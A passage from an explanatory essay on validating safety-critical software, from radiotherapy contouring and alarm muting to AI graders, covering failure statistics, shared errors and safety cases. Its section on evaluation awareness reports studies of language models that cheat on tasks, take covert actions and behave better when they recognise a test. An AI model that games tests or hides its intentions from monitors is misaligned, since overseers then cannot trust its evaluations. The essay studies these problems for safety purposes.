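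Littlewood and Strigini put the argument in terms of belief as well. Suppose a tester starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then runs it for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To be confident of much more than that, the tester must have had good reasons for confidence before the test began.

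Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but run quickly in tests. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes only 16 days. Contouring software is similar because it runs once per scan and testers can feed it stored scans at any time. At two minutes per scan, 100 computers could process three million scans in about six weeks.

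But testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the program. The London oncologists took about 56 minutes to outline a prostate patient by hand. At that speed, reference outlines for three million patients would take 2.8 million hours, or more than 1,600 working years. Littlewood and Strigini write in their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the test setup and the method of judging answers are trustworthy.

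None of this rules out using outlines without review, because they do not need such low failure rates. In the earlier hypothetical case, it took 498 to 2,995 clean cases to show that the software matched reviewers who catch 70% to 95% of gross failures. Alarm software is closer to the limit of what testing can show. If 100 hospitals each have 1,000 alarms a day, wrongly muting one in a million would silence about 37 real alarms a year. Testing for a rate that low would take about three million recorded alarms, which an expert would need 50,000 hours to label at one minute each.

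A grader produces many scores, but what matters is the release decisions it contributes to, and there are few of those. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how far past successes justify trust in a development method. After n successes in n attempts, and with no prior opinion, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1) / (n + 2). If a grader has contributed to ten release decisions and all ten proved sound, the chance that the next is sound is 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% is a high chance of error for a decision that could affect millions of people. Because the formula ignores any other evidence about the model, the 8% is a reason to gather more evidence rather than an estimate of the actual risk.

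### One error at every hospital

Shared software changes how errors are spread, even if the average number of patients affected stays the same. Suppose 100 hospitals treat 1,000 patients a year each, and each hospital independently has a 1% chance of adopting a bad contouring habit that affects all its patients that year. On average, 1,000 patients a year are affected. If all the hospitals instead use one program with a 1% chance of an equally bad fault, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance that all 100,000 patients are affected in one year. With separate habits, the chance that 10,000 or more are affected in one year is below one in a million.

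Shared errors are also harder to notice. When staff at one hospital have a bad habit, its results look different from its neighbours', and a doctor who moves there from elsewhere may object. Comparing hospitals doesn't reveal a fault they all share, and neither does a second opinion from a hospital that uses the same software. However, a manufacturer can correct a known fault everywhere with one update, whereas retraining thousands of people takes years.

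A second program from a different developer can guard against errors in the first, but the two may fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If each fails on one case in 1,000, independent failures would coincide on one case in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate teams wrote 27 versions of one program. When the researchers ran them on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

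Two programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. One cause is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two contouring programs never fail on 99% of patients, but each fails half the time on the other 1%, who have unusual anatomy. Each program fails on 0.5% of all patients. If their failures were independent across all patients, both would fail on 0.0025%. If their failures are independent only among the patients with unusual anatomy, both fail on 0.25% of all patients, which is 100 times as often.

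This also matters for people who check software, since anatomy that causes a program to make errors may also confuse a clinician. Graders have the same weakness as the supervisory agents described earlier if they come from the same developer as the model they grade and were trained on similar data.

### Why the tolerance should be strictest near the limit

The closer the planned dose is to its limit, the smaller the error that can push the real dose over it. Take the 26 Gy limit on the mean dose to a parotid gland. Suppose ordinary outlining errors make the calculated dose wrong by an amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation σ of 1 Gy. If the errors are normally distributed and the plan reports a dose D, the chance that the real dose exceeds the limit L is

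P = 1 − Φ((L − D) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column shows how small σ would have to be to keep that chance at 1%.

| Dose in the plan | Chance that the real dose exceeds 26 Gy | Largest σ that keeps the chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Gy | Practically none | 2.6 Gy |
| 23 Gy | 0.1% | 1.3 Gy |
| 25 Gy | 16% | 0.4 Gy |
| 25.8 Gy | 42% | 0.1 Gy |

The 25.8 Gy plan therefore needs a far more accurate outline than the 20 Gy plan does. Plans close to the limit may be common, because planners balance the dose to healthy organs against coverage of the tumour and have little reason to go far below the limit.

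A hospital could use this by waiting until after planning to decide which outlines to review. With a σ of 1 Gy, it could send a clinician every parotid outline whose plan reports more than about 23.7 Gy, and use the rest unchecked. This rule covers ordinary errors, but the hospital would still need a separate check for gross failures. If the software has outlined the wrong structure, for example, the plan might report 5 Gy and pass.

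A grader with a pass mark has the same weakness. Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 1% of its answers are dangerous, and the grader flags 70% of dangerous answers and no safe ones. A model with 0.5% dangerous answers passes, and one with 5% fails because the grader flags 3.5% of its answers. But a model with 1.4% also passes, because the grader flags only 0.98%. The developer could correct for the grader's known miss rate, or have people review any model whose score is near the pass mark.

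### When the AI recognises the test

Validation relies on a system behaving the same way in tests and in use, but language models do not always do so. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an AI agent respects warnings it encounters during a task. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

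In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. Their beliefs about what the test measured mattered more. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. In an experiment by Hsu and Arnesen, telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

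In other tests, by contrast, models have behaved better when they knew they were being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

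Developers have acknowledged the problem in their own results. OpenAI trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. However, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted these results. The grader described by cheema judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's report gives little indication of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

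Testers cannot rely on discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%, but the rate of mentioning the test unprompted fell from 11% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

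It might be possible to detect from a model's internal activity when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models studied had internal signals that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. But such a signal does not necessarily show whether the model recognised a particular test. To examine that, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

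The size of the effect is still disputed. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of openly available models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the answers little or not at all.

Even partial recognition can ruin a statistical guarantee. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 5% of real cases but in only 0.1% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests. Its failure rate in testing is

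0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

Passing 299 cases without a failure should show that the failure rate is below 1%. If the model behaved in tests as it does in use, its chance of passing all 299 would be less than one in four million. If it can recognize test cases, the chance is 17%. A larger test would not help, because it would only measure the 0.59% failure rate in tests more precisely. Testers cannot add a fixed safety margin either, since tests can overstate or understate the failure rate in use.

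Tests still have some value in these conditions. OpenAI found that models that scored better on the test generally did better in real use, so the test could rank them. But a release decision usually depends on how often a model misbehaves, which a ranking does not measure.

These findings do not apply to ordinary segmentation networks, because all the studies examined language models, which read instructions and can reason about their purpose. A segmentation network only labels the points in a scan, and nothing in its training would lead it to treat a test scan differently from a patient's. It may still do better in tests than in use if the test scans are more like its training data.

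### What can be added to testing?

One reply to these objections is that people fail too, so the AI should be compared with the process it would replace. Littlewood and Strigini note that where people are known to fail often, as in some surgery, even a moderately dependable machine may reduce the risk. Some radiotherapy checks seem to be like that, since the physicists missed every planted margin error. This argument concerns average failure rates, though, and does not address shared errors.

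Another reply is that glucose sensors and defibrillators already act without review, with other safeguards to limit the harm from an error. Engineers use the same arrangement in other fields, such as nuclear power. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needs has to come from separate systems. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, and that many trials is feasible for many kinds of software. Littlewood and Strigini later stressed that the right limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

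A hospital could apply the same idea to alarm software by never letting it mute cardiac arrest alarms and having it briefly delay other alarms instead of cancelling them. The software would then have to meet a much lower standard of proof.

Hazard analysis, which device manufacturers already do under ISO 14971, can direct testing towards the errors that matter most. The analysis is easier if the designers have kept the dangerous functions separate and simple. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a system's reliability accurately only if it has few interacting parts. A large language model is hard to divide into separate, simple parts. Hazard analysis also misses problems that nobody thought of, and this matters more for a general AI than for software limited to a fixed list of organs.

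Independent checks also help, although less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that using several different versions of a program can be expected to make a system somewhat more reliable than using one. For organ outlines, a useful check would work differently from the contouring software, for example by comparing each organ's volume and position with known anatomy.

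A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Evidence supports each claim, and the assumptions are explicit. For a contouring product, the main claim might be that unreviewed bladder outlines are at least as safe as reviewed ones. The evidence could include a bound on gross failures, dose calculations for every failure found, a test of the automatic check and a plan for restoring human review.

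AI developers are starting to use safety cases as well. OpenAI plans to make adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave, a core source of evidence for its own. In November 2026 it also signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers:

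- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about tests is weak if models recognise when they are being tested. The claim about internal use depends on monitors that may miss some attempts, and the claim about reasoning depends on models revealing their intentions. The claim about training is useful partly because it does not rely on how a model behaves during tests.

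Anthropic also plans to keep several parallel lines of argument because models' ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. This helps less when the arguments share an assumption. Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If both assume that the model behaves the same in tests and in use, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that both are wrong is at least 5%. Littlewood and Strigini similarly expected that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test would raise confidence only modestly.

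### Which parts of the medical approach transfer?

The rules for running a test are the easiest parts of these standards to transfer. A developer of any of these systems can define the permitted use, set the acceptance criteria beforehand, report every attempt and name the version tested. The developer can also ban specific errors and count them separately. For a grader, that might mean listing dangerous behaviours that it must never pass and setting a minimum catch rate for each.

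The sample-size calculations apply almost unchanged to outlines, and to alarms if testers account for several alarms coming from the same patient. For a grader, the calculations can support a claim about how often it misjudges transcripts like those in the test, but not a claim that a new model is safe to release, because the transcripts may not represent how the model will behave in use.

Monitoring after release works less well for a grader than for medical devices. The FDA is considering accepting less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This can work for outlines, since a hospital can restore review and correct the plans of patients still in treatment. With alarm software, the hospital would have to keep recording and checking a sample of the muted alarms. With a grader, monitoring begins only after the model is in use, and the developer can no longer withdraw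 the model if others have copied it. A grader therefore needs the strongest evidence before release, when evidence is hardest to get.

A developer can still safely use a grader to block a release or send transcripts to people, as the routers for organ outlines were meant to do, provided a pass alone isn't enough to justify release. A false alarm then takes up time, but a danger the grader misses may still show up in the other evidence.
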